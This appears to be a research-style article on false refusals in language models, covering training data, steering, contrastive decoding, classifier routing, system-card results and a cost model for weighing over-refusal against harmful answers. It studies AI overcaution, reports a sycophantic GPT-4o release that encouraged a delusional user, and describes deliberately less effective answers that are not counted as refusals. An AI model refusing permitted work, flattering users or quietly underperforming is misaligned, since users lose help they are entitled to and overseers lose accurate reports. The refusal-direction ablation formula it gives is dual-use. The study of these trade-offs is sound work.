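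The training method also contributes, because reinforcement learning exaggerates whatever the reward model favours. The constitutional assistant fell back on stock phrases when it was trained for too long, even though its developers had set out to eliminate evasion. Lambert calls such over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, and his lecture lists false refusals among its symptoms. His claim that developers' choices determine which behaviour a model overdoes is therefore better supported than his attempt to play down the method's role.

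The same tendency appeared with a different reward in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings from users. The model responded approvingly to nearly anything, and encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

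## Reducing false refusals while still declining harmful requests

The most direct way to reduce false refusals is to add borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data. For example, a helpful answer about killing a computer process weakens the link between the word "kill" and refusing, while ordinary instructions in the training data do little to weaken it. Developers can combine such examples with explanation-only responses, contrastive refinement, gradient projection or a reward for safe completions.

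In recent tests, borderline examples made models answer many more harmless prompts, but often made them slightly less likely to decline harmful ones.

### Writing and checking borderline examples

Developers usually start with a harmful prompt and have a language model rewrite it as a harmless request with similar wording. For example, a request to get into a neighbour's wifi could become a question about resetting one's own router. A model then writes a helpful answer. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write a harmless variant of each of 1,000 harmful requests. They used DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to respond to the variants, and kept the 915 examples that passed a filter for harmless intent.

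A borderline prompt that every model already answers adds little. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, therefore kept only prompts that at least one existing model refused. They generated them in a loop:

1. A language model lists the people, places, objects and ideas in existing harmful prompts, along with the relationships between them.
2. A generator model uses this material to write a prompt that sounds harmful but is not.
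3. Another model judges whether the prompt is really harmless. The generator uses its comments in the next attempt.
4. Several other models respond to the prompt. If none of them refuses, the generator tries again.
5. A final check confirms that the prompt is harmless even though a model refused it.

The loop produced about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Human annotators reviewed the candidates for the test set and selected about 1,100 that a model could safely answer in a suitable context. Each answer in the training set distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, responds to the safe reading in detail, and warns about the unsafe one.

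*Safety for Whom?* uses paired examples. A generator turned each harmful political prompt into a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a harmless request on the same topic, which it should answer. For example, one might ask for propaganda about an election and the other for facts about it. The researchers discarded pairs that were off topic or badly formed.

The source of the training answers may also affect false refusals. When the same team used general harmless prompts with answers from another model, their tuned model refused 15.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It refused 5.2% when they used answers that the model itself had written before tuning and a classifier had checked. In a second version of the experiment, the rate fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. Training on a model's own answers changes its behaviour less, which may be why it helped. But the team had not checked the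 other model's answers, so the checking could also explain the gain. The model also gave slightly more unsafe responses after training on its own answers.

### Choosing the mixture

Developers have to decide how many borderline examples to add. When Meta developed Llama 3 in 2024, it tried many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and compared their false refusal rates and violation rates (how often responses broke the safety policy). The best mixture depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be about as safe, and the larger model was better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones. A mixture chosen with a small model could therefore contain more refusals than a large one needs. Meta also used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the most difficult risk areas.

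Wang and colleagues tested their 915 borderline examples on two reasoning models, adding them to 1,000 examples of safe responses to harmful prompts. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1% on average, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The models' average score on reasoning tests rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%. The models still refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts, even though borderline examples made up almost half of the mixture.

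Zhang and colleagues used a much smaller share. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of their borderline examples (just under 10% of the mixture). They used two kinds of general data, a broad set of instructions and a set of worked solutions for training reasoning models. The table shows the results for their two largest models. SORRY-Bench is a set of harmful prompts.

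| Model and general data | OR-Bench prompts answered at least in part | Safe responses to SORRY-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions | 45% → 65% | 95% → 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 53% → 77% | 92% → 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 98% → 100% | 33% → 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | 98% → 100% | 44% → 97% |

With the instruction data, the models answered many more borderline prompts and became slightly safer. The reasoning models became far safer, even though all 1,300 added prompts were meant to be harmless. The models had evidently learned to be cautious from the warnings in the answers.

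The scoring makes these results look better than they are. It counts "safe partial compliance", in which a response engages with the request but avoids anything harmful, as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that responded this way to every prompt would therefore score 100% on both. The fine-tuned models had learned to write answers roughly like this. Kim and Kim used a stricter standard that counts a response with a disclaimer as a refusal, and many of the same answers to harmless prompts might fail it.

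Zhang and colleagues also tested 29 existing models on their own prompts. Llama 3.2 1B answered 78% of them in full, while Llama 3.1 405B answered only 56%. The test contained only harmless prompts, so a small model that answers nearly everything, including requests it should decline, could still do well. The results therefore may not contradict Meta's finding that larger models handle borderline prompts better.

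### Harmless and harmful requests on the same topic

*Safety for Whom?* shows most clearly what happens when a model is trained on refusals without harmless examples to balance them. The team trained Qwen3 8B only on about 40,000 refusals of harmful political prompts. After four passes, it refused 85% of harmful political prompts in a test, up from 9%. The same training raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. Most XSTest prompts have nothing to do with politics, so the model had learned to refuse far more broadly than the training topic required.

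The researchers tested the effect of the harmless half of each pair by comparing two models. Both trained on about 32,000 refusals, and one also trained on 4,986 harmless political requests. The loss for the harmless examples penalised the model for moving away from its original predictions, so these examples mainly preserved answers the model would have given before tuning.

They then tested both models on 1,539 new pairs of harmless and harmful requests. The extra examples reduced refusals of the harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16% (443 fewer) and refusals of the harmful ones from 91.88% to 87.72% (64 fewer).

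This trade-off is worthwhile if the 64 failures are minor, but the result may not hold in other settings. It comes from one model and one topic, and the same method generated the training and test pairs. The team has not fully checked for near duplicates between the two sets, so some of the improvement could come from training on prompts very similar to the test prompts.

### Reasoning before refusing

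Having the model examine a request before deciding whether to refuse may also help. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) first asked existing chat models to reason step by step before answering. Gemma 7B then answered 68% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 52%, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 93%, up from 87%. Neither model complied with more than 2% of the harmful prompts, with or without the step-by-step reasoning.

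The team then fine-tuned 15 pretrained models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful prompts. In one version of the data, the response to each harmful prompt was a plain refusal. In two others, a short reflection on the request came before the refusal. Llama 2 70B answered 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on plain refusals and 96% after training on refusals with reflections written by GPT-4. The model trained with reflections was no more likely to comply with harmful requests.

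Reflections that the pretrained models generated themselves helped less and slightly reduced safety. Gemma 2 9B complied with 7% of the harmful XSTest prompts after training on its own reflections, compared with 4% after training on plain refusals.

The training data included no borderline prompts with helpful answers, so the gain must come from the responses to harmful prompts. Part of it may come from the position of the refusal, since Kim and Kim also saw fewer false refusals when the refusal came after the explanation. A reflection also has to address what the user is asking, as do the explanations that worked best in their experiment.

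The benefit of including reasoning in safety data depends on the kind of model. Wang and colleagues cut their 1,000 safety examples down to the final answers. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on these answers alone responded safely to 54% of harmful prompts, compared with 90% when the examples included the reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, the answers alone worked better, with 98% safe responses compared with 91%. A developer should therefore test both formats before adding reasoning to the safety data of a model that normally answers without reasoning first.

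### Changing the response without retraining

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is generating a response. Activation steering works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers compare the average activations for prompts that the model refuses with those for prompts it answers. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation, they can remove the refusal component by replacing h with

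h′ = h − (h · r) r

Adding a multiple of r makes refusals more likely. Removing a general refusal direction also makes a model answer harmful prompts, so methods for reducing false refusals either use a direction specific to borderline prompts or steer only when a prompt seems harmless. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity and some computation in advance.

Contrastive decoding needs only the model's scores for the next token. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed that a model often has a helpful opening among its candidate first tokens even when it refuses. When a user asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, Qwen3 8B assigned 61% probability to "I", which began a refusal, and 0.4% to "Sure".

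Their method runs the model twice on the same request, once normally and once with the added instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" Let z(w) be the normal score for token w and z*(w) the score with the instruction. The differences z*(w) − z(w), converted into probabilities, give a refusal distribution D(w), which is highest for the tokens that the instruction favours most. If P*(w) is the probability with the instruction, the method chooses the next token using

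P*(w) ± 4.5 × D(w)

The method adds D only if the token most likely with the instruction is also the most likely without it, and that token's probability without the instruction is at least 90% of its probability with it. Otherwise, the method subtracts D.

Suppose the only possible openings are "Sorry" and "Sure". For a borderline prompt, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.95 with the instruction. Since 0.60 is less than 90% of 0.95, the method subtracts D. Here D is 0.93 for "Sorry" and 0.07 for "Sure", so the results are about −3.2 and −0.3, and the method chooses "Sure". For a harmful prompt, "Sorry" might have a probability of 0.97 normally and 0.99 with the instruction. The method then adds D, which makes the refusal even more likely.

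Qi and colleagues tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on three sets of borderline prompts and three sets of malicious ones. They compared their method with a steering method called Surgical and with SelfCD, an older form of contrastive decoding that always subtracts the refusal distribution. The table gives averages over the three models:

| Method | Borderline prompts refused | Malicious prompts refused |
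|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Surgical (steering) | 22.5% | 97.2% |
| SelfCD (always subtracts) | 21.7% | 93.1% |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 19.2% | 99.6% |

The adaptive method lowered refusals of borderline prompts by 10.35 percentage points, or about a third, with almost no change in safety. SelfCD made models much less safe because it weakened refusals of malicious prompts too.

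The adaptive method depends on the model being less certain when it refuses a harmless prompt than when it refuses a malicious one. If the model is equally certain about both, the method strengthens the false refusal. This may be why Gemma 2 9B still refused 63% of the OR-Bench prompts, down from 79%. Each model already refused nearly all of the malicious prompts, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request well enough to make the model less certain.

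### Routing sensitive requests to another model

A developer can also use a separate classifier to block harmful requests or responses, but the classifier makes mistakes too. In 2024, Meta tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, on its largest Llama 3 model. Checking users' prompts in English reduced violations by 76% but nearly doubled false refusals. Checking the model's responses instead reduced violations by 75% and raised false refusals by only 25%. A response to a borderline prompt is probably easier to classify because it shows whether the model provided anything harmful.

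According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, uses classifiers to send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The weaker model is also less able to help with a dangerous request.

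Routing affects a few topics heavily. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a switch to another model on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the other model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

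Anthropic has since loosened these safeguards. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also serve harmful purposes (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed harmful requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the drop mostly reflects fewer false alarms.

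Organisations with a legitimate need can also apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), this is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards for general use. Verifying applicants gives the developer information about their purpose that a model cannot get from an ambiguous prompt, however much refusal training it has had.

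Besides routing a request, a developer can avoid an open refusal by making the model's answer less effective. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage from Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 about measures that make the model less effective at helping to develop other advanced language models. A count of refusals would not include a deliberately less effective answer, although it could be just as unhelpful.

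### What current system cards report

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. In the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic says that the model's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model and that it still responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful requests.

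These descriptions are consistent with the near-total refusals that Vals AI found. Anthropic's low rates cover different topics from the ones where the classifiers intervene most, so a biologist and a novelist could have very different experiences of the same product. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses. They blocked such uses less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. The company accepted a wider safety margin because the model was more capable at cybersecurity.

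The trade-off between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones also persists across versions of a model. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, according to Anthropic's system card.

### Comparing two models

The two models from the political experiment show how much a comparison can depend on the mix of requests. The model trained without the harmless examples does better on harmful requests, refusing 91.88% of them compared with 87.72% for the other model, but much worse on harmless requests, refusing 32.94% compared with 4.16%.

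To choose between them, a developer needs to know how many harmful and harmless requests users will send and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the developer considers answering a harmful request 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The table shows the errors in 10,000 political requests, assuming for simplicity that every harmful request the model does not refuse gets a harmful answer. The weighted error total is the number of false refusals plus 20 times the number of harmful requests answered.

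| Harmful share of requests | Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cautious | 1,647 | 406 | 9,767 |
| 50% | Balanced | 208 | 614 | 12,488 |
| 10% | Cautious | 2,965 | 81 | 4,585 |
| 10% | Balanced | 374 | 123 | 2,834 |

The cautious model is better when half of the requests are harmful, as in the test set, and the balanced model is better when a tenth are. With fewer harmful requests, the balanced model's extra failures to decline them become rarer, while the cautious model refuses more harmless requests.

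More generally, if h is the harmful share and a harmful answer is c times as bad as a false refusal, the balanced model is better when

0.2878 × (1 − h) > 0.0416 × c × h

The left side is the number of false refusals it avoids per request, and the right side is the harm from the additional harmful answers. The two models are equal at a c of about 7 when half of the requests are harmful, about 62 when 10% are, and about 6,900 when one in 1,000 is.

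Few people would set c near 6,900 for an insulting slogan about a politician. A developer could reasonably set it far higher for practical help with a biological weapon, and choose the more cautious model even though almost everyone who asks about biology has a harmless purpose. Routing strengthens the case for caution in such areas because it reduces the harm from each false alarm.

The calculation leaves out ordinary requests that do not resemble harmful ones, and these can matter more than their low refusal rates suggest. If only 100 of 10,000 requests were borderline, the cautious model would refuse about 29 more of them than the balanced model. But if the balanced model refused an extra 0.5% of the other 9,900 requests, that would add about 50 false refusals. The balanced model would then refuse more harmless requests overall, despite its much better score on borderline prompts.
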